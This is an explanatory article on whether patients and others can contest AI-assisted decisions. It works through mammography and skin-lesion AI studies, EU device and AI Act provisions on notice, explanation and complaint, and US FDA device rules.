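# The right to contest AI decisions in medicine and beyond

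## Contesting a decision and monitoring a system

Hospitals, insurers, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about individual people, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a health plan pays for a treatment, or whether an applicant gets a loan. To contest such a decision is to challenge it as wrong or unjustified and require someone to reconsider it. Contestability is the degree to which a system and the organisation using it allow people to contest decisions effectively. The affected person is whoever the decision is about. That person may never use the software, as when a hospital runs a patient's scan through a program the patient has never heard of.

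Lawmakers have begun to extend long-established practices of appeal and complaint to AI. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, recommends that people adversely affected by an AI system be able to challenge its outcome. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) includes a right to contest certain automated decisions.

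Much of the regulation of medical AI relies on a different safeguard, performance monitoring, which means checking a system's accuracy, errors and safety across many cases after it is in use. This is part of a wider duty known in device law as post-market surveillance. EU rules require manufacturers to actively gather and assess information on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology.

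Monitoring measures how often a system errs across many people, whereas a contest is about whether one decision about one person was wrong. The error rate can't settle this, because even a very accurate system gets some people wrong, and a poor one still gets most people right.

### What monitoring catches

A single patient cannot detect some faults, such as drift, a change in how a system performs as the patients or the equipment change. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold for calling a woman back using images from 2016, and by 2023 that threshold was badly off. In the first two weeks or so, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at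 the other, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Had the system been live, a woman it called back could not have known from her letter that the threshold was wrong.

Equipment can cause the same sort of problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, retrospectively applied a commercial system to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. The system scores each image from 0 to 100, and the researchers simulated a rule that flags every score of 23 or more. The rule caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens machines and 90.5% on the GE machines, but 65.7% on the Philips machines. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. Philips images scored roughly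 ten points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, a problem no one could have suspected from a single mammogram. A separate threshold for Philips raised the share of cancers caught to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three.

Differences in accuracy between groups of patients also show up only in pooled data. A patient with dark skin whose melanoma was missed cannot tell from that one case whether the system is less accurate on dark skin or the error was chance. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that systems for diagnosing skin lesions scored 0.07 lower on darker skin, on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

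Monitoring also has the advantage of not depending on complaints, which people mostly don't make. *Only 8% of major preventable adverse events after hip arthroplasty*, a Swedish study of 1,998 hip-replacement patients, found that patients filed compensation claims for 8% of the serious injuries that better care could have prevented, even though filing is free. Reports about faulty devices are sparse too. For that reason, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that where AI clears X-rays with no radiologist involved, radiologists should re-read a random sample of the films it passed as normal. Such an audit can find a rare fault that no patient has noticed and that individual complaints would probably never reveal.

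Monitoring is hard to do well, but there is no real substitute for it with faults of this kind. Cancer is rare among women who attend screening. Kelly and colleagues had only 73 cancers in 9,266 cases, and they found drift hard to detect because the mix of women changed so much from week to week.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The limits of monitoring are clearest where the AI works well. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk, sent the low-risk ones to one radiologist and the high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports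 the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Based on the figures in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening missed 82 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 93 of 355 in the other. False alarms were about as common in both groups. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per 1,000 participants. That difference could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the higher sensitivity (p = 0.031).

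A trial comes before routine use, so it is not strictly monitoring. But a screening programme that monitored the same system would collect the same kind of numbers, and Kristina Lång, the trial's lead author, called for continuous monitoring wherever health services introduce such tools. The numbers would correctly show an improvement. Each of the 195 women would find out that she has cancer, but she would not learn from those numbers whether somebody should have seen it on her earlier mammogram.

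Most of the 195 probably did not have a wrong reading in the sense that matters for a contest. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Radiologists had originally read these mammograms without AI. In 260 cases (60.6%), the cancer was not visible on the old image. In 113 (26.3%), the signs were so subtle that the two radiologists did not count the cancer as missed. In the other 56 (13.1%), the original readers had overlooked or misjudged something they could have acted on. If the same proportions held for the 195, about 25 of them had a wrong reading in this sense.

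English figures give a lower estimate. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* reports that of every 100 interval cancers that services review, 80 follow a normal mammogram, 13 would not have been detected by most readers, and 7 would have been. At that rate, most readers would have detected about 14 of the 195. Both estimates are uncertain. AI may change which cancers go undetected at screening, and radiologists who already know that a woman has cancer are quicker to see it on the earlier mammogram, a bias that Lång and colleagues acknowledge in their review. Distinguishing an error from an excusable miss also requires judgement. English screening units differ in how they classify these cases, and a recent Norwegian review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, used four grades where Lång and colleagues used three.

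Only someone who re-reads individual mammograms can identify which women are the 25, or the 14. English screening services do this. Under the official guidance, *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, the service compares a woman's old screening images with her diagnostic ones, normally within six months of the diagnosis, and she has a right to ask for the result. In the few cases where the duty of candour applies (a legal duty to be open with patients when care goes wrong), the service should write to her and offer her the result. The readers who handled her original mammogram should not run the meeting where she hears it. If she wants to complain or seek compensation, staff should tell her how.

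This is close to a contest, though the service starts the review itself, and only after a diagnosis. The service also uses the re-reading for the programme's statistics and training, so the same work can support both safeguards. A fair objection to individual review is that radiologists are scarce and their hours would do more good on new mammograms than on old ones. Correcting a threshold can help thousands of future women, whereas re-reading an image does nothing about a tumour that has already grown. But where a service already re-reads the images to learn from them, telling the woman what it found takes fairly little extra work.

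In the Swedish trial, mammograms with a low AI risk score went to one radiologist instead of two. A woman with an interval cancer who wanted to know what went wrong would therefore need more than a second look at the image. She would also need to know her score, how many radiologists read her mammogram, and whether the software had marked the right spot.

A missed cancer is unusually hard to contest because the patient learns of it late. A woman who gets a wrong all-clear has no reason to object until she falls ill, whereas a borrower whom a bank turns down knows the same day. A woman whom the service wrongly calls back has further tests, which normally clear her without her having to argue.

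### What a contest is not

Several other protections sit close to contest, and laws and companies sometimes offer one of them in its place.

An explanation tells someone why a decision was made or what part the AI played in it. It may give them grounds to contest the decision, but it obliges nobody to review it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* points out that people also need a channel for requesting intervention and possibly a correction. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, go further and argue that the usual explanation techniques do not even show that a decision was wrong. For example, an explanation might reveal that a bank's model would rate a rejected applicant as a lower risk if she asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some cases similar to hers,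 but the decision to reject her could still be correct.

Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better outcome next time. A bank that advises a rejected applicant to pay off a debt and reapply is offering recourse, and its advice assumes that the rejection was right. An applicant who contests the rejection argues that it was wrong because she would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues make this distinction and observe that computer scientists have worked far more on recourse than on contesting decisions. In medicine, recourse often makes no sense because a patient cannot change what her mammogram shows and resubmit it.

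Human oversight takes place while a decision is being made. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, which presumably stopped some errors by the software. But the radiologist works for the screening service and has not heard from the woman, who may not know there is anything to discuss. If the radiologist and the software make the same mistake, oversight has already failed by the time she could object. Human review takes place later, when a person reconsiders the decision at the affected person's request.

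Someone may also refuse AI from the outset. In the London study 43 women opted out, although they were refusing to take part in research, not refusing an AI reading that would affect their care. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* treats rejecting AI as a form of contestation, referring mainly to organisations that decide against buying a system. Refusing AI is not contestation in the narrower sense of challenging a particular decision. A patient who declines AI gets a human reading, which can also be wrong, and accepting AI does not mean agreeing to live with its mistakes.

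Patients can get compensation only after they have been harmed. Sweden's *Patient Injuries Act* (1996) entitles a patient to payment when there is an "overwhelming probability" that an incorrect diagnosis caused an injury, and it sets the standard at what an experienced specialist would have done. A woman whose cancer was invisible on the mammogram would therefore presumably get nothing. A woman who is paid receives an acknowledgement of sorts, but the payment does not itself correct her diagnosis. But a patient can contest a decision without having been injured, ideally early enough to prevent an injury.

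AI may also make compensation harder to win. In *Patientskadeersättning i den artificiella intelligensens tidsålder*, a Lund University law thesis, Sitell (2025) concludes that the opacity of AI systems makes it difficult for a patient to prove that the device was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Sitell proposes that courts should be able to order manufacturers to hand over logs and technical documentation. These records would also be useful for contesting a decision.

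### Five questions

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes two attempts to list what a working contest requires. Lyons and colleagues (2021) describe a sequence in which the person gets notice of the decision, notice that they may contest it, an explanation, a way to start the contest, and then a review. Kaminski and Urban (2021), two legal scholars, ask for meaningful notice and explanation, an opportunity for human review, and a process for correcting wrong outcomes. Adding an outside body to these requirements gives five questions that apply equally to a hospital, an insurer, a bank or a ride-hailing company.

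1. Does the organisation tell the person that it used AI? Someone who doesn't know this can still complain about the result, but will not think to ask for a risk score or a log. It helps little if the notice leaves out that a contest is possible.

2. Can the person get reasons? These have to concern their own case. A general description of how the software works would not tell a woman why only one radiologist read her mammogram.

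3. Can the person state their side and have a human reconsider? The reviewer needs the competence, the information and the authority to change the outcome. Without all of these the involvement is not meaningful, and a reviewer who sees only the software's output has little to go on except the software.

4. Must the organisation change a wrong outcome? A duty to listen is weaker than a duty to correct. In medicine the correction may be a new reading or a further test, and sometimes it comes too late to help.

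5. Can the person go to an outside body? This might be a court, a regulator or a specialised panel. Under the *Patient Injuries Act* an injured Swedish patient who disagrees with the insurer can ask the Patient Claims Panel, whose members must include representatives of patients' interests, for an opinion on the claim. The patient has one year from the insurer's final position to do so.

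## Diagnostic AI under the EU's medical device and AI laws

In the European Union, software that helps doctors diagnose disease comes under two main laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 treats it as a medical device, like a scanner or a hip implant. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for AI systems, with the strictest rules for high-risk systems. Both laws mainly regulate products and leave most of what happens between a doctor and a patient to national law.

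A hypothetical case helps show what duties the parties owe each other. A man asks his family doctor about a dark mole on his back. She photographs the mole, an AI tool classifies it as benign, and she sends him home. The tool carries a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. A year later, a dermatologist finds a melanoma in the same spot.

### Duties under the Medical Device Regulation

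Before selling the tool, the manufacturer had to carry out a clinical evaluation, which means assembling and assessing evidence that the tool performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For a lesion tool, the evidence would typically include tests on images of moles with known diagnoses. Software that informs diagnostic decisions falls into risk class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer has to satisfy a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check devices, rather than certify the product itself. The man plays no part in this because he isn't yet a patient.

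Post-market surveillance begins once the tool is on sale. At least every two years, or every year for classes above IIa, the manufacturer must write a safety report on the data it collects, which include complaints. If the man writes to the manufacturer, it must look into what he reports to learn about the device, but it has no duty to examine his photograph again or tell him what it found.

The rules on vigilance are closer to his situation. A manufacturer that learns of a serious incident must report it to the national regulator, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if the patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse. Indirect harm counts, so a late cancer diagnosis can qualify. However, an incident has to involve something like a malfunction or a drop in performance, and it is not clear that the man's result did. If the manufacturer's own studies showed that the tool misses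 8 in every 100 melanomas, the manufacturer could argue that his was one of the expected misses and that the tool was working as documented.

The manufacturer also has to learn of the case. The MDR requires governments to encourage reports from patients as well as health professionals, so the man can write to the regulator himself. The regulator must then inform the manufacturer, which has to file an incident report or explain why it thinks the incident was not serious. If the regulator disagrees, it can demand the report anyway. This is the closest the MDR comes to a way of contesting a decision, because one person's complaint obliges a company to give a reasoned answer. But the answer goes to the regulator and concerns whether the device needs fixing, and nobody has to reconsider whether the mole was benign.

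If there is a fault, the manufacturer must take corrective action, for example by changing the tool's threshold or withdrawing it from sale. It must also send a safety notice to users, which in device law means whoever operates the device, here the doctor. The notice can advise doctors to call back patients whose results are in doubt, which could save other patients from the same mistake. The man would hear of the notice only if his doctor told him.

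One provision does help injured patients directly. If a regulator has reason to believe that a device caused damage, it must, on request, help the patient obtain the manufacturer's documentation. There are exceptions for data protection and intellectual property, and the regulator can decline where courts ordinarily handle such disclosure. The man would learn from the documents how the manufacturer tested the tool, but they might not contain anything about his own image.

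Hardly any of these duties apply to the doctor. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* points out that device law mainly regulates manufacturers and places no comparable obligations on the hospitals and professionals who use AI. The MDR therefore doesn't require the doctor to tell the man that she used the tool, give him reasons for the result, or look at the mole again if he asks. His best practical remedy is to ask another doctor for a biopsy, which doesn't depend on EU law but does require him to suspect that something is wrong.

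### Notice, complaint and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act's provisions for a notice, a complaint and an explanation look more useful to someone who wants to contest a result. Whether they help the man depends on whether the lesion tool is an Annex I or an Annex III high-risk system. An Annex I system is AI in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, if that product must be assessed by an outside organisation called a notified body. An Annex III system is AI for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the vast majority of AI medical devices need a notified body's assessment, which automatically makes them high-risk. The lesion tool is therefore an Annex I system.

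Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to inform people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The lesion tool is not an Annex III system, so the AI Act does not require the doctor to tell her patients that she uses it.

Article 86 has the same limit. It gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the "output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", excluding critical infrastructure systems under point 2, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*). The lesion tool is high-risk and its result plainly affected the man's health, but Annex III does not list the tool.

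That leaves Article 85, under which anyone with grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, an article on what the law means for health care, confirms that patients can use it. But a wrong result is not in itself an infringement. The man would need grounds to think, for instance, that the developer had trained the tool on unsuitable data or had failed to warn doctors that it was less accurate on dark skin. He is unlikely to have such grounds without documents he has no right to see. The authority must take his complaint into account when it plans and carries out its checks, but it does not have to rule on his case.

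Some of the Act's other duties do cover the lesion tool and could produce useful evidence. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep any system logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. A log might show the score the tool gave the mole and how close it was to the threshold. But the Act gives the man no right to see the log, and after a year the doctor may have lawfully deleted it, unless the rules on medical records require her to keep it longer.

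### Whether patients can demand an explanation

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) takes a more hopeful view of Article 86. The paper describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer. When the patient asks why, the radiologist has only the score and a heat map of the regions that influenced it. Ankolekar argues that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of such recommendations, because much medical software is high-risk and deployers of high-risk systems must explain the decisions those systems shape.

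Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot had already concluded the opposite, that Article 86 does not apply to AI medical devices and that in health care the right exists only for a few uses, such as emergency triage and insurance. The wording of Article 86 supports them, because it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Diagnostic software is usually high-risk, as Ankolekar says, but it gets that status through Annex I. This applies to the lung scan software as well as the lesion tool.

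The lesion tool probably doesn't fall under Annex III's entry for AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential services, including health care. If a public health service let the tool decide who may see a dermatologist, a lawyer might argue that it was judging eligibility. That argument seems weak, because deciding whether a mole looks dangerous is a clinical judgement, whereas eligibility suggests a question of entitlement. The triage entry doesn't apply either, because it covers emergency triage, not the "triaging" of referrals in dermatology clinics.

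A patient may have a better claim to an explanation under other laws. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot note that every member state protects informed consent, which entitles patients to enough information to decide about a treatment. This would help the patient with the lung nodule, who has to decide whether to have a biopsy or an operation. It would help the man with the mole less, since his doctor proposed no treatment for him to consent to. Data protection law also provides a right to an explanation, but as Ankolekar acknowledges, it seldom covers clinical AI because a clinician normally makes the final decision.

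Ankolekar's practical advice is more convincing than the legal claim. Ankolekar says an explanation for a patient should cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are. The known weaknesses are probably the most useful part for someone who wants to contest a result. A patient with dark skin who learned that the tool was less reliable on skin like his would have a good reason to ask for a second look, while the heat map would give him much less to go on.

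### Emergency triage and health insurance

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot list the health-related uses that Annex III does cover, including software for sorting emergency department patients by urgency, for classifying emergency calls or dispatching ambulances, and for assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance. A patient whom triage software ranks as non-urgent should get a notice and can ask the hospital for an explanation. A customer whose health insurer's software has raised her premium can ask the insurer for one if the effect on her is significant enough.

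AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) observes that the right can apply even when an AI system only advises a human, which makes it wider in this respect than the equivalent right in data protection law. The article also warns of a loophole in Article 6(3). A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, and the right to an explanation then no longer applies. Systems that profile individuals cannot use this loophole, so an insurer that scores its customers' health would find it hard to rely on. The maker of a simple tool for sorting emergency calls might have a better chance.

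Even so, the AI Act gives the triage patient and the insurance customer only part of what a contest needs.

| Under the AI Act | Lesion tool | Emergency triage software | Health insurance pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the deployer tell the person? | No | Yes, Article 26(11) | Yes, Article 26(11) |
| Can the person get reasons? | No | Yes, Article 86 | Yes, Article 86 |
| Can the person get a human review? | No | No | No |
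| Must the deployer change a wrong outcome? | No | No | No |
| Can the person go to an outside body? | Complaint about a breach of the Act, Article 85 | Complaint about a breach of the Act, Article 85 | Complaint about a breach of the Act, Article 85 |

A hospital that fully explains its triage decision has done what Article 86 requires, even if it ignores an obvious mistake the patient points out. In an emergency department, the explanation would also tend to arrive too late to affect how long the patient waits. An explanation is more useful to the insurance customer, because she can still dispute her premium and can take the explanation to an ombudsman or a court if national law allows it.

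It seems odd that someone with an expensive insurance policy has a stronger right to an explanation than someone with an undiagnosed melanoma. The Act's history partly explains this. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission's original proposal contained no right to an explanation. The Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to keep wrong decisions to a minimum, and existing legal routes to deal with the rest. Negotiators later added the right, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. For devices, the Act still relies on requirements for the product, an approach that the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm criticise for giving individual patients too little protection.

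Some software falls under both annexes. A program that ranks emergency patients by their symptoms and vital signs will often be a medical device as well as a triage system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires providers of such systems to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but it leaves open whether patients keep their Annex III rights. They probably do, because Annex III only adds to the high-risk category, and nothing in Article 86 excludes a listed system because it is also a device. On this reading, Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's statement that devices fall outside Article 86 makes sense for devices that are high-risk through Annex I alone. They also count emergency triage among the uses that the right covers.

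### When the rules apply

The regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems, which include medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. In the recitals, the legislators blame late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities for the delay.

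The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied, on paper, since 2 August 2026, because the omnibus did not postpone it. The delay affects Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes that the omnibus does not change the dates of other obligations. The notice duty in Article 26(11), which is in Chapter III, does not apply until December 2027.

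Probably no one can use Article 86 yet. It covers high-risk systems, and legislators have postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a second obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Chapter III rules start to apply, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design later changes significantly. Every triage system in use today will already be on the market when those rules start to apply in December 2027. Taken literally, Article 111(2) means that no hospital has to explain its triage decisions before then, and perhaps not afterwards if the software stays the same. A court could read Article 86 more generously, since legislators chose not to postpone it, but the text offers little support for that reading.

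The transitional rule also matters for the man with the mole. If the manufacturer first sold his tool before August 2028, the high-risk requirements may never apply to it, and an Article 85 complaint would have almost no basis. The recitals extend the exemption to later copies of the same model. However, developers tend to update AI products, and a big enough update would bring the tool under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but it is unclear whether these include tools for public hospitals.

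### The proposal to move medical devices

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Medical devices are currently in Section A, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside device law. The Act hardly applies to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into the law for each sector instead. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

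That outcome followed a dispute. Parliament voted in March 2026 to move devices as well, as Medical Device Network reported, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the Council's position prevailed. The question is still open because a separate bill would make the same move. The Commission published that bill, COM(2025) 1023 (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025), in December 2025. It would revise device law and amend Annex I. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026) explain in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* that the Commission would then have to set AI requirements for devices through further legal acts, taking the AI Act's high-risk chapter into account.

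RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes a committee version of the bill that largely retains the Commission's proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a December vote in Parliament. The Council would also have to agree, and it has already refused this move once.

Industry's main complaint is that manufacturers have to satisfy two laws that both require risk management, quality management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. In its reaction to the omnibus deal, MedTech Europe (2026) called for AI requirements to be placed inside device law, which it said would avoid overlapping obligations while maintaining high standards of safety. The complaint is partly justified, since duplicate paperwork doesn't help patients, but the omnibus has already addressed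 some of it. A single assessment covers both laws, and by August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip requirements of the AI Act because device law protects people equally well. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, even said that developers would face the same requirements in either section. If so, the move would benefit industry less than its campaign suggests and would also pose less risk to patients, at least as regards the product itself.

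*Medical AI at Risk*, whose three authors include van Kolfschooten, opposed the move when Parliament was considering it for the omnibus. They object that safeguards would depend on future acts with no guaranteed date or content, while hospitals are already using the systems. They also argue that device law misses risks such as biased training data. Their most telling point is that the AI Act requires hospitals, as deployers, to monitor high-risk systems and have trained staff oversee them, and device law has no equivalent. Team-NB's reassurance was about developers, so it does not address this point.

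Neither camp was arguing about the right to contest a result, and the man with the mole would have no right to an explanation in either section. If devices move to Section B, he would lose only the right to complain to a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, because Article 85 is not among the articles that still apply to Section B products. He could still report an incident under device law. The patient in the emergency department might lose her right to an explanation under Article 86. If her triage software is a device, the Act's statement that "only" certain articles apply to Section B products could be read to cover it, and Article 86 is not one of those articles. Lawmakers could prevent this by adding a sentence confirming that Annex III rights survive the move.

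### Claims for damages

A patient who has been harmed can try to claim compensation. Member states must bring the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. If the man's copy of the lesion tool were older, he would have to rely on the previous directive, from 1985, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers standalone software.

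The new directive makes a claim easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that the case is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules address the problem of proof that Sitell identified in Swedish law. They could also give the man access to the logs and test results that he had no right to see under the AI Act.

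In *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, written while the directive was still a proposal, Solaiman and Malik (2024) objected that liability rules apply too late, after the harm, and would probably have limited reach. The man's case supports their objection. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a tool that misses a few melanomas, as its documentation warned, may well provide that safety. He would also have to show what harm the lost year did to him. If a surgeon removed the melanoma before it spread, the man might have very little damage to claim for, even though the tool's answer was just as wrong.

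## Diagnostic AI under United States medical device law

If the man with the mole lived in Ohio, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would normally have had to authorise the lesion tool before the manufacturer could sell it to his doctor. This federal agency regulates medical devices and does most of the reviewing that the EU leaves to notified bodies. After the wrong result, device law would help him about as little as it does in Europe, but other American laws would help a little more.

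### Clearance, approval and updates

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk (class II) devices. For this route, the manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test results to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification instead. A high-risk (class III) device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

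Clearance through 510(k) is little evidence that any one result is correct. If an earlier lesion tool misses 8 in every 100 melanomas, a new tool that misses about as many may well count as equivalent. Still, the review is a substantial requirement, and the FDA has kept it for some of the most common medical AI. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the agency rejected a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including software that assesses lesions for cancer.

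AI models change more often than scanners do, and a significant change to a device ordinarily means a new submission. Since 2022, federal law has let a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

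A plan for the lesion tool might allow retraining on more photographs of dark skin, as long as the new version catches at least as many melanomas as the old one on a fixed set of test images. The update could help future patients, but nobody has to run the man's old photograph through the new version. The update could also make his case harder to investigate, because by the time a dermatologist finds the melanoma, the practice may be using a different model from the one that classified the mole as benign. He would need to know which version his doctor used.

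### Monitoring after sale

Few binding rules on monitoring apply to a typical class II tool. The manufacturer must report certain adverse events and run a quality management system that includes complaint handling. The FDA can also order further studies of some devices. Most of what the agency asks for beyond this is in nonbinding guidance.

The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled device software has been a draft since January 2025. It recommends what manufacturers should submit before sale and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. It was on the agency's second-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

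The FDA is at an even earlier stage on measuring how devices perform in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing clinic. Such tests can miss faults like the badly set threshold in the London mammography study. The FDA asked what people measure, how they detect drift, and what should trigger a closer look. It took comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance and proposed no change of policy. The American Hospital Association replied that the FDA should pursue monitoring standards for vendors, scaled to risk. Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this work.

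The FDA mentions patient-reported outcomes as a possible source of data in one of its questions, but none of the questions is about whether patients should be told when the device got their own case wrong.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, whose outputs can vary and evolve. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but some faults would emerge only after they had affected patients. Patients would then have more need of a way to contest their own results.

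### What a MedWatch report sets in motion

The man can report the missed melanoma himself through MedWatch, the FDA's system for reporting problems with drugs and devices. The FDA acknowledges the report but contacts him again only if it needs more information. Device reports go into a public database, and a cluster of similar reports may prompt an investigation and eventually a safety warning, a change to the labelling or a recall.

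His report matters because his doctor probably has no duty to make one. Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, a hospital must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. But the regulation expressly excludes physicians' offices. If he says nothing, like most of the injured hip patients in the Swedish study, the manufacturer may never learn of the case.

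Once a manufacturer learns of a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, it has 30 calendar days to report it. The deadline is five working days if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A melanoma that grew for a year could qualify. The regulation counts poor design, inadequate labelling and user error as possible causes, so a manufacturer would find it harder than in the EU to dismiss the case as one of the tool's expected misses.

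The FDA doesn't decide whether the tool or the doctor was wrong about the patient's mole, and it doesn't have to give him an answer. His report also doesn't oblige the manufacturer to give the regulator a reasoned answer, although it would in the EU.

### The exemption for clinical decision support

Some software that helps doctors with diagnosis is not a device at all in American law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software that meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

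1. It does not analyse a medical image, or certain kinds of signal such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

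The lesion tool fails the first criterion. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses an image of a lesion to identify whether it is malignant or benign. If the doctor had instead typed in a description of the mole and the man's age and family history, and the program had listed next steps drawn from guidelines, it might well have been exempt. It would then not legally be a device, so the FDA would not have reviewed it before sale, and a MedWatch report about it would not trigger the manufacturer's reporting duties.

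The fourth criterion is supposed to make up for this. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and what data they used, so that a doctor can judge whether it suits her patients. It should also show which facts about the patient the recommendation used and flag any that were missing. A patient who wanted to contest the recommendation would need much the same information. The exemption gives it to the doctor, but device law doesn't require her to pass it on, so the patient's protection depends on her questioning the software for him.

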